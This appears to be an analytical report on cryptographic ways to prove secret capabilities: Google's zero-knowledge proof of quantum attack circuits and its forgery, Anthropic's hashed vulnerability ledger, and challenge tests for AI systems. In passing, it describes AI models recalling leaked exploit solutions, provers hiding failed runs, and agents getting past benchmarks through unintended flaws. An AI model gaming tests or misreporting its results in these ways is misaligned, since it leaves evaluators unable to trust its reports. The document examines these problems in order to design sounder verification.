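Google's program feeds the whole circuit into SHAKE256, a hash function that can produce as much output as needed, and turns the output into 9,024 random inputs. Changing a single gate produces a completely different set, so Google couldn't know the inputs before it finished the circuit, or change the circuit to suit them without getting new ones.

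Suppose a circuit gives the wrong answer on 1% of all inputs. It passes one random test with probability 0.99, and all of them with probability

0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130

A cheating prover could keep making harmless changes to a bad circuit until it passed, but would need about 2^130 attempts. If a live verifier chose the inputs, the prover couldn't retry in secret, and 1,375 correct answers would be enough to bring the chance of successful cheating below one in a million.

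Retrying does work for circuits that make fewer mistakes. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes about once in 8,300 attempts. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, using a copy of Google's test, to design better circuits for the same step. Each entry contains a number coded as pairs of operations that cancel out, so contestants can change the number to get new test inputs without changing what the circuit does. Of 400 accepted entries, the only improvement in 19 was a luckier number. A version of the best entry in July failed on 0.19% of 100,000 fresh inputs. A circuit with that error rate would pass the test about once in 30 million attempts.

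Google's proof therefore shows that its circuits are right at least 99% of the time, but not that they are always right. This is enough for an attack, because the attacker could run it again if it failed. Long and colleagues roughly estimate the failure rate of a full attack by adding up the error rates of its 28 additions. If each has an error rate of 1%, the attack would fail at most 28% of the time.

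### Running the test in secret

Anyone with the circuit could repeat this test, but Google had to convince people who didn't have it. It used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on inputs that stay secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone can prove that the program produced 5 without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

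In Google's case the secret input is the circuit, and the program does four things:

1. It computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and makes it public.
2. It derives the 9,024 test inputs from the circuit.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the stated limits.

This is an instance of Blum's general claim that anyone holding data that passes a test can prove that it passes without showing it. SP1, the virtual machine Google used, translates the program into instructions for a simple processor. Each instruction changes the processor's state according to a fixed rule, so a correct run can be written as a long table in which every row follows from the one before. SP1 divides the table into pieces of about four million instructions, proves that each piece follows the rules, and combines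 these proofs into one.

SP1's proofs at this stage were not zero-knowledge, so Google wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof, which is very short and hides the inputs. But Groth16 relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough quantum computer could break it and forge the proof.

This didn't weaken Google's claim in 2026, because Google said only that it had designed an attack, and nobody had a machine that could run it. But if a state claimed to have a quantum computer that breaks elliptic curves, a Groth16 proof would be worthless as evidence. Google's proof also won't convince anyone who first sees it after such computers exist, unless they can establish that it was made earlier.

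### From one addition to nine minutes

To get from the proof to the cost of a full attack, Babbush and colleagues used a formula. Shor's algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers, or 512 bits in total. The team's method handles 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 additions, and known shortcuts save four of them. Before each addition the computer has to look up a point in a table of 2^16 entries, and it does so three times. The number of Toffoli gates in the attack is therefore

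28 × (G + 3 × 2^16)

where G is the number in a single addition. With 2.7 million gates per addition, the total is about 81 million, and with 2.1 million it is about 64 million. The attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. These results are within the limits that Google announced. The formula isn't part of the proof, but it comes from published research that any specialist can check.

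The most widely quoted figures, nine minutes and half a million physical qubits, also depend on assumptions about the computer. Babbush and colleagues assumed superconducting hardware that makes one error in a thousand operations and connects each qubit to four neighbours. They also assumed an efficient way to store qubits and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. Adding a 50% margin to that reaction time gives 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. The computer could do half of the work before receiving the key to attack, which leaves about nine minutes.

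A reader could accept the proof and still reject Google's estimate, because it assumes that a machine about 400 times as large as the largest in 2026 would work as well as the team expects. The largest machines now have only about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026).

### A forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of its own, which passed Google's verification. It appeared to show that the company had a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit is impossible, because without Toffoli gates it couldn't even multiply two bits.

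Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, had found bugs in the program that Google ran inside the virtual machine. The program skipped some of the usual input checks because each one makes a proof take longer to produce. Ryan could therefore supply malformed operations that acted as Toffoli gates but were not counted. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. Ryan used this to erase bits in a single operation, which quantum gates can't do because they must be reversible. Much of the difficulty of designing quantum circuits comes from this rule, and without it Ryan could use methods from ordinary computing. The first version still needed 1,288 qubits, and Ryan needed some clever arithmetic to get below Google's 1,175.

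The cryptography worked as intended, and the forged proof correctly established that Google's program had accepted a secret file. People had taken this to mean that the file contained a working quantum circuit, but that conclusion and the chance of one in 2^130 both depended on the program having no bugs. Anyone who knew about the bugs could cheat every time, and Trail of Bits says nobody could have distinguished its forgery from a proof of a real breakthrough.

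Google fixed the program and produced new proofs for the same circuits. Babbush and colleagues' revised version, dated 15 April, fixes a bug that had allowed attacks on the proof's soundness, according to its record. The circuits passed the corrected test, and Trail of Bits agreed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. For about two weeks, though, readers had to rely on Google's honesty, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

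Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its program with thorough instructions. Verifiers need to see the checking program to know what was tested. But publishing it doesn't guarantee that someone honest will find the bugs first. A dishonest prover who finds one will keep quiet about it, and the prover often wrote the program.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from experts on quantum computing to programming languages, compilers and the cryptographers who design proof systems. According to the newsletter quantumzeitgeist, the company WarpSpeed reports that its AI agents found further gaps in the contest's verification. The agents also designed a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, which the company certified with a zero-knowledge proof.

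### How Schrottenloher rebuilt the circuits

On 1 June Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published two complete circuits with costs close to Google's:

| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
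| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

For a full attack, Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Schrottenloher tested them on 10,000 random inputs but, to save time, didn't simulate every gate. Google's test was stricter in that respect, but anyone can test Schrottenloher's circuits further.

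He found the main idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, which members of Google's team had published in October 2025. Adding two points requires a division and a multiplication in arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, and these take up about 90% of the gates. Earlier circuits used a version of Euclid's algorithm that changes two pairs of numbers side by side, which takes a lot of memory. The circuit in the October paper works on one pair first, recording every operation, and then replays the record on the other pair.

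To multiply a number y by 3 in arithmetic that wraps round at 7, for example, the circuit starts with the pair (7, 3). When the second number is odd, the circuit swaps the two numbers if the first is larger, then subtracts the first from the second. It then halves the second number, whether or not it subtracted.

| Step | Operations recorded | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | (3, 2) |
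| 2 | Halve | (3, 1) |
| 3 | Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 1) |
| 4 | Subtract, halve | (1, 0) |

The replay starts with (y, 0) and undoes the steps from last to first, doubling where they halved and adding where they subtracted. The pair becomes (y, y), then (3y, y), (3y, 2y) and finally (7y, 3y). In this arithmetic 7y is zero, so only 3y is left. Running the replay backwards divides by 3.

Gidney writes that the two sets of circuits share the same key ideas but differ in their details. The team had known that anyone could work out those ideas from its earlier papers, and it hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Some specialists had already guessed that there was little new to hide. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, an April discussion on a NIST mailing list, Marcel Tiepelt found the results "not so surprising" and thought they probably came from optimisations similar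 to published ones.

Google's description of its result had also given some help. To explain what it had proved, Google had to say that the circuit added points with reversible arithmetic and that the attack handled several bits at a time. Babbush and colleagues considered this harmless because all recent designs had used both techniques. They also disclosed that the circuits need about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. Schrottenloher's circuits need about 4.4 per bit, plus a small additional number, so he could tell that he was close to Google's figure.

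The difference between Google's two circuits was also informative. One uses 250 more qubits than the other, and the numbers in the calculation are 256 bits long. Schrottenloher explains that a circuit with room for one more number of that length can save gates during the replay, and that this is precisely the difference between Google's two versions.

### What a proof gives away by existing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day his paper appeared and argued that Google's approach would have failed even if the team hadn't published the main idea beforehand. One reason he gave was that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on such a problem by a hundred.

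The contest supports this. Eigen Labs launched it at the end of May as a direct result of Google's paper, and Justin Drake, who co-wrote the paper, helped organise it. More than a hundred people took part, and they did most of the work with AI agents. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was half that of Google's circuit with the fewest gates.

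That comparison favors the winning entry, because the contest task was slightly easier than a full attack. Long and colleagues adapted the circuit to the full task, using 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. This was still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits, but the adapted circuit was wrong more often than Google's may be. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repaired circuit with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates made no errors on 100,000 test inputs.

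*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a circuit from the contest to split the attack into 102 separate runs. Each run needs 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, compared with up to 70 million gates in Google's version. The attack requires more computation overall, but a quantum computer would have to run without a serious error for a much shorter time.

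Gidney's next objection is that just knowing a problem has a solution can be a great help in solving it. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Researchers who know that a 1,175-qubit circuit exists won't assume they have reached the limit at 2,000 qubits and give up.

The contest's participants knew Google's figures from the start, but with the older method they only reduced the qubit count from 2,715 to about 2,000. After they adopted the method in Schrottenloher's paper, they reached 1,168. None of their AI agents had independently made the connection with the October paper. This suggests that hiding the method slowed people down even when they knew what was possible, but the evidence is weak because Schrottenloher's paper appeared within days of the contest's launch, when few people had joined. Long and colleagues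 don't claim to know whether the agents would have found the idea with more time.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the circuit from people who study the proof, but Gidney also points out that publishing it reveals who has the secret, and so whom to threaten or torture for it. Gidney writes that if working quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources.

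All three objections also apply to a plain announcement. Google would have attracted attention and identified itself even if it had published only its estimates. The proof made these problems worse mainly by making the claim believable, since competitors are less likely to spend months trying to match a claim they doubt. Better cryptography can't remove this effect, because the purpose of the proof is to make people believe the claim.

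Gidney concludes that the benefits of the proof were negligible and that researchers should "just publish openly". But Babbush and colleagues' original argument still has some merit. Gidney's objections show that a secret may not last after an announcement, but even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Here they had nine weeks, which is far too little time to replace a blockchain's cryptography. The delay also didn't matter much because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. We can therefore learn little from this case about the value of a short delay when an attack would work immediately.

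### Which failures would happen again?

The team's worst mistake was trying to protect an idea it had already published. Another prover could review its own publications first, though Gidney warns that this is harder than it sounds. Quantum circuits for very different purposes use the same adders and multipliers, so keeping one improvement secret means withholding others too. A flaw in a specific program would be easier to keep separate from published research, but the program's owner might find it by searching.

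More careful programming would have prevented the April forgery. But any proof of this kind depends on a program that decides what counts as success, and Google's had serious bugs even though it was written by experts, including the leading cryptographer Dan Boneh. Other provers should expect the same problem, especially with more complicated tests. They can reduce the risk by publishing the program and letting the verifier's engineers attack it before anyone relies on a proof.

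The dependence on elliptic curves came from Google's choice of proof system, so a prover with a different claim or a different system could avoid it. But no proof system can stop someone else from making the same discovery. The proof protected Google's copy of the circuits, and there is no sign that anyone extracted them from the proof, but Schrottenloher could build his own.

The proof also persuaded people less than its mathematics might suggest. In the April discussion Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, defended it by saying that anyone could verify Google's claims without seeing the circuits. In June he wrote in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) that Schrottenloher had turned a "claimed but unverifiable" result into a confirmed one. The proof had been available all along, but the forgery had happened in the meantime, and specialists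 are used to trusting circuits they can examine.

Google could have disclosed less by proving a weaker claim. Stating a single limit of 1,500 qubits, for example, would have hidden the revealing difference between its two circuits. The warning would have been less precise but still alarming. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement in December disclosed even less to competitors, but it left Mozilla planning for a danger it couldn't check.

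## Could an AI lead be shown with sealed findings and challenge problems?

Google proved that it had made one discovery. A company or state that claims a lead in AI is claiming that its system can make discoveries repeatedly, which a single proof can't establish. To support this claim, it could seal many findings and open them later, or let a rival set new problems for the system.

Anthropic tried sealed findings in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before such models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every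 major operating system and web browser. The software's owners had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers.

### Fifteen hashes

Instead, Anthropic published the SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents, each of which reports a flaw or contains code that demonstrates one. The flaws affect web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and cryptographic libraries, among other things. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw.

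Once a document is public, a matching hash shows that Anthropic had it, word for word, on 7 April, when the hash appeared. To cheat, the company would have had to prepare two documents with the same hash, which would take about 2^112 attempts with the 224-bit hash it used.

Until the files are opened, the hashes prove almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Once a file is opened, readers can test whether the flaw is real, but a human expert may have found it, or Anthropic may have bought it from a broker. The hash can't show that an AI wrote the report, or how often the AI failed before it succeeded.

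In mid-July the post still showed all 15 as hashes. One of them may describe a flaw that is already public. According to the post, the model had found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several customers share one computer. The flaw allowed a customer to write into the host's memory. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, has thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw that sounds much the same in Firecracker, AWS's own monitor. Outsiders can't tell whether the two are the same until Anthropic reveals what was hashed.

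### What the opened files contained

In May Anthropic started a public ledger of hashes. By 2 November it had listed 7,349 (Anthropic, 2026), each for a finding it had reported, or planned to report, to the maintainers of a piece of open-source software. After the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the sealed file with a report on the flaw. There is no public count of opened files, but the closest figure is the 217 entries marked as fixed, about 3% of the total.

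The sealed files vary a lot in how much they say:

| Flaw | Date given for the hash | Date of the patch | What the sealed file says about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn, memory error | 9 April | 4 August | What goes wrong and why |
| wolfSSL, forged signatures | 5 April | 7 May | A short title and the type of flaw |
| wolfSSL, weak encryption | 7 May | 7 May | A title, the type and one sentence |
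| Linux, memory error | 8 May | 4 March | A two-word title |

The most useful of the four is Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026), about a flaw in a program that imitates other processors. The sealed text explains which invalid values make the program write outside its memory. Trail of Bits, the firm that forged a proof to beat Google's, confirmed the flaw and rated its severity medium. If the date is right, Anthropic had described the flaw nearly four months before the maintainers released a patch.

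Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) is at the other extreme. The published report describes an error in a Linux file server in detail, but the sealed file contains only the project's name, a severity rating, some dates and the title "nsfd one", which looks like a misspelling of nfsd, a different file server. The hash also dates from two months after the patch. Better evidence that Anthropic knew about the flaw early is that, according to the report, the person who reported it for Anthropic also wrote the patch.

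The dates are a weakness too. Anthropic warns that they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. By its own account, it revealed Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) on 20 May, but according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the ledger only became public on 22 May. Outsiders saw the hashes and the contents at the same time, so these two hashes never committed the company to anything. A commitment is binding only once others can copy it, so a prover should publish each hash immediately, somewhere it can't edit.

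The files also lack the random key that a good commitment needs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists everything in them, and the only part that looks random is an identifier of eight letters and digits. A computer could try all of the roughly three trillion possible identifiers. An attacker would also have to guess the rest of the file, which is infeasible for a long technical description but much easier for a file that is mostly blank.

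### Sceptics and other evidence

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Tom's Hardware complained that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reviews, and Anthropic had extrapolated from them to the remaining flaws.

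The sample has since grown. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that this rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 83%. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe, so the firms aren't reviewing a random sample. They also count a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

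Maintainers have been less impressed than the firms. In September Garrity compared findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six low in severity and had not yet assessed nine.

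VulnCheck also criticised the programme for producing only 217 fixes. Cornelißen found this unfair, because Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, and noted that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. The ledger marks 419 entries as withdrawn and about 1,650 as duplicates, together 28% of the total. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the file stays sealed and nobody can see whether the finding was wrong. Someone could use the same method to seal a hundred predictions and open only the three that came true. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so readers can at least count the files it hasn't opened.

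The April post also described a few repaired flaws in full. One let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by sending them malformed network packets. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) found the repair in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic also reported that an earlier model had written working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

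Willison's check shows that the flaw was real and that people had missed it for decades, but it can't show that an AI found it. The best evidence for that comes from organisations that used the model themselves. Anthropic reported that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, had over five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI found that more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws were published across the industry in June as in any month before the April announcement. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 to Anthropic. The partners may fix their own software without crediting Anthropic, but other companies' models find flaws too, so the surge doesn't show who has the lead.

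### Letting the rival choose what to open

A state that wants to keep its system secret can't lend it to a rival the way Anthropic lent its model to partners. But it could improve on Anthropic's ledger by letting the rival choose which files to open. Anthropic opens files as their deadlines pass, and many of the opened files describe flaws that maintainers could patch quickly. Those files may not be typical of the rest.

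Suppose a state has sealed reports on 200 flaws in its rival's software. The rival picks 20 at random, the state opens them, and all 20 are real. If 86% or fewer of the 200 were real, a sample of 20 would all be real less than 5% of the time. The state loses those 20 flaws because the rival will now repair them, but the rival has good reason to believe that most of the other 180 are real.

The state may lose more than the 20 flaws it reveals, because several flaws may have the same cause. If the 20 reports show that one programmer kept making the same mistake, the rival can search for that mistake everywhere and find many of the other flaws. The sealed reports also show only what the state has already found. A large team of people could have collected them over ten years, in which case the state has no AI lead and would be slow to replace the flaws it loses.

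### A test with fresh problems

Yung's protocol tests whether a prover can factor numbers by giving it new ones. A rival could test an AI system in a similar way, with problems from mathematics, programming or security:

1. The parties agree on the kind of problem, the number of problems, the deadline, the pass mark and a program to check the answers.
2. The verifier writes 1,000 problems with solutions and sends a commitment to each problem and each solution.
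3. The parties draw 59 of the problems at random.
4. The verifier opens those 59 problems, and the clock starts.
5. Before the deadline, the prover sends a commitment to each of its answers.
6. The verifier opens its own solutions to the 59 problems.
7. The prover opens its answers, or proves in zero knowledge that they pass the checking program.

To draw a problem fairly, the verifier commits to a number, the prover announces another, and the verifier then opens its commitment. They add the two numbers and use the last three digits of the sum as the problem number. If the numbers are 617 and 845, the sum is 1,462, so they use problem 462. Neither side can steer the result, because the verifier fixes its number first and the prover chooses without seeing it.

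The order of the last three steps stops the prover from copying the verifier's solutions and stops the verifier from getting new problems solved, as in Okamoto, Chaum and Ohta's five-message protocol. Afterwards the verifier can open some of the unused problems so the prover can check that they were of the agreed kind.

### Fifty-nine correct answers

If a system solves each problem with probability p, it solves n problems in a row with probability p^n. A system that solves 95% of problems therefore has about a 5.1% chance of solving 58 in a row and about a 4.8% chance of solving 59. A verifier who sees 59 correct answers out of 59 can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 95%. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a success rate of 95% or less would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

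A test can also allow some failures, or aim for a higher rate or more confidence:

| Success rate to show | Confidence | Failures allowed | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 95% | 0 | 59 |
| Above 95% | 95% | 1 | 93 |
| Above 95% | 95% | 2 | 124 |
| Above 95% | 99% | 0 | 90 |
| Above 99% | 95% | 0 | 299 |

The parties have to choose a row before they start. If a prover that fails one of the first 59 problems can always persuade the verifier to continue to 93, a system with a 95% success rate passes about 7.5% of the time instead of less than 5%.

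The arithmetic also assumes that the problems are independent. If all 59 are versions of the same puzzle, a system can solve them all with one trick, and the test is little better than a single problem. If the problems involve finding flaws in software, the verifier should use many programs written by different people.

A system can be far ahead of its rivals while solving far fewer than 95% of hard problems. *ExploitGym*, a test built mainly by academic researchers, asks models to exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17%, while the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases.

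The prover therefore has to beat its rival's current ability to show a lead. Suppose the rival's best system solves 10% of problems of a certain kind, and the prover solves 12 out of 30. A system with a 10% success rate would solve at least 12 only about once in 65,000 tests. At 95% confidence, the prover's true rate is at least about 25%. This is strong evidence of a lead, even though the prover failed most of the problems.

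The verifier can measure its own system on the same pool of problems before the test, which outsiders can't do. If it keeps only the problems its system failed on a single try, an equally capable system can appear to be ahead by luck. For example, if the verifier's system solves each problem half the time, an identical system would solve half of the problems kept. Running the verifier's system ten times on each problem and keeping only those it fails every time largely prevents this, because a problem it solves half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being kept.

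### Hidden people and hidden computers

The prover could give the problems to human experts and present their answers as the work of an AI. A short deadline and a large number of problems make this harder. Professional security testers told Anthropic that some exploits its model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. If a verifier sets 59 problems of that difficulty and allows one day, the prover would need dozens of teams, each working many times faster than normal.

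No deadline can rule out the possibility that experts guided the system or chose the best of its answers. Whether this matters depends on the claim. A rival that fears attacks on its ports has to worry about how quickly the prover can find a new way in, with or without expert help. But that help matters if the prover claims that its system can do this in thousands of places at once, because the prover can copy software but not experts.

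Computing power is harder to control. A deadline limits time but not the number of machines, so a system that needs a whole data centre for each problem may look the same as one that needs a single computer. In the OpenBSD search, Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A prover that reported only that run would make its system look roughly 400 times cheaper than it was.

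Setting more problems at once costs the prover more, but a rich state can pay. To show that its system is also efficient, the prover would need to prove which model produced the answers and how much computation it used. For some threats, the system's efficiency won't matter to the target, because a state that only has to break into one port can afford to spend a lot on it.

### Leaked problems and unreported failures

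AI models can pass a test by remembering answers from their training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to instructions that people had already published. The benchmarks described by Cheng and colleagues have several defences:

- In *SCONE-bench*, models attack smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. The 2026 version uses 12 attacks that became public only after the models' training data ended.
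- In *ExploitGym*, a successful exploit has to fetch a secret code that the test generates for that run.
- In *ExploitBench*, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the test repeats each exploit with the computer's memory arranged differently. An exploit that relies on addresses copied from an earlier run fails.

If the two states are hostile, the prover may also steal the problems. The verifier can reduce this risk by writing them shortly before the test, on computers with no outside connection. A prover that stole them anyway would have shown an alarming ability to break into the verifier's systems, but it would not necessarily have the capability it claimed.

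Unreported failures are a problem whenever the prover runs the test itself. Anthropic ran its own models on *ExploitBench*, then gave the results and full transcripts to the researchers who had built the test. The researchers verified that the reported runs were genuine, but they couldn't tell from the transcripts whether any runs had been left out.

A system with a success rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of solving 59 problems in a row. If it can take the test in secret as often as it likes, it has an even chance of at least one perfect score after 14 attempts. A live test prevents secret retakes because only the verifier can supply the problems, and the verifier knows how many times it has done so. But the prover could take the test privately with 14 different countries and publicise only a perfect score. Anyone who wasn't present should therefore ask whether the prover announced the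 test beforehand.

### Who chooses the problems

In a 1535 contest in Venice, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each freely chose 30 problems for the other to solve. Fior had learned a secret rule for solving one type of cubic equation, and all of his problems were of that type. Tartaglia, who knew that Fior had a rule, worked one out shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 within hours, while Fior failed most of Tartaglia's more varied problems. As Gidney warned about quantum circuits, knowing that a solution exists can help a rival find it.

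Drawing problems at random from a large pool stops either side from choosing individual problems, but whoever writes the pool can still favour one side. A verifier that doesn't want to be convinced might fill it with almost impossible problems. One fix is for each side to write half of the pool and for the parties to report the results for each half separately. Only the verifier's half is evidence of ability, because the prover already knows the answers to its own half. The verifier can use the prover's half to see what the prover considers fair.

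Because the verifier must already have the solutions, the test is also limited to problems the verifier could solve or make. To test abilities beyond its own, the verifier needs problems that are easier to make than to solve. It can create them by multiplying primes or hiding a flaw in a program, though planted flaws may be too easy to find. It can also use natural problems that someone has solved but not published, but these are scarce.

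Scoring can also go wrong. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview fetched the secret code in 226 cases, but in 69 of them it got in through a flaw other than the intended one. Those 69 should count as successes if the aim is to learn whether the system can break in, but not if the aim is to measure whether it can exploit a particular difficult flaw. Unless the parties settle this in advance, each can later choose the count that suits it.

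### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics avoids several of these difficulties. Problems are plentiful, and a computer can check an answer if someone writes it in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Publishing the answers also reveals little about the system that found them. Similarly, Anthropic published the attack on the signature scheme HAWK in full without giving readers the means to build the model that found it. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack took about $100,000 of computing.

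In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a public version of the challenge protocol. They posted ten questions from their own research, which they had solved but never published, along with encrypted answers, and released the key about a week later. AI companies had to produce their proofs without seeing the official ones, though nobody drew the questions at random or supervised the companies' work.

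OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten questions and at first thought six were probably right, but later accepted that one of those six was wrong. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model try an approach again, and for some questions they had picked the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind reported six correct answers from its system Aletheia, but the experts who judged them disagreed about one. Ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Six correct answers out of ten give a 90% confidence interval of about 30% to 85% for the true rate.

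In October OpenAI published results on a much larger scale: 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Readers could not estimate this rate without the total number of problems, and they have only OpenAI's word for that number.

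Such a release is nevertheless strong evidence of ability. A model can't remember the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and it would take an extraordinary team of mathematicians working in secret to make progress on 372 such problems at once. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. OpenAI didn't need a zero-knowledge proof to make its claim believable, because it could publish the answers while keeping the model secret.

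This doesn't work when the answers are dangerous, such as a proof that a widely used cipher is weak. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh's *zkPi* (2024) showed how someone can prove in zero knowledge that they have a Lean proof of a public statement. Lean checks a proof by applying a fixed set of rules, one step at a time. The prover's software turns the record of these steps into equations and proves that the prover has values that satisfy them all. *zkPi* puts into practice Blum's general claim about formal proofs.

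The software could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library within four and a half minutes each. Proofs of research results are usually much longer than those in these libraries. The parties could save work by accepting the library as correct and proving only the new part, but the prover would first need a complete Lean proof, which more than half of OpenAI's papers lacked.

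The verifier also has to read the statement carefully. If a definition contains a mistake, a theorem that sounds important may be trivial, and the proof will still pass. Trail of Bits exploited the same weakness in Google's checking program.

A single proof of this kind shows only that the prover holds a proof, which a person may have written. In the challenge protocol, such proofs could also show an ability. The verifier would send 59 new statements in Lean, and the prover would return a zero-knowledge proof for each before the deadline. The verifier wouldn't need its own solutions, so it could ask questions that nobody on its side can answer. But it would still learn whether each statement is true, which a dishonest verifier could sometimes exploit. For example, it could submit the claim that its rival's favourite cipher has a certain weakness, and learn from a successful proof where to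 start looking.

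## Can a developer prove a test score for a model nobody else may see?

A challenge test shows that the prover can get problems solved, but the verifier can't tell which AI system solved them or whether people helped. The prover could remove part of this doubt by proving that a particular model produced the answers, while keeping the model's details secret. Researchers call such methods zero-knowledge machine learning. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides them into proofs about training, testing and using a model. A proof about testing establishes that a model the prover has committed to gets a given score on a given set of questions.

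A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so a company or state with a lead in AI has reason to hide them. A computer can test whether given weights produce given answers, so by Blum's argument a developer can prove in zero knowledge that they do. But large models have billions of weights, and proving every processor instruction, as Google's virtual machine does, would take far too long. Researchers have therefore developed methods that exploit the simple, repetitive arithmetic of neural networks.

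### One small layer

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

- First output = 0.2 × first input − 0.1 × second input
- Second output = −0.3 × first input + 0.1 × second input

If the inputs are 3 and 5, the outputs are 0.1 and −0.4. The layer then applies a non-linear rule. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer passes on 0.1 and 0.

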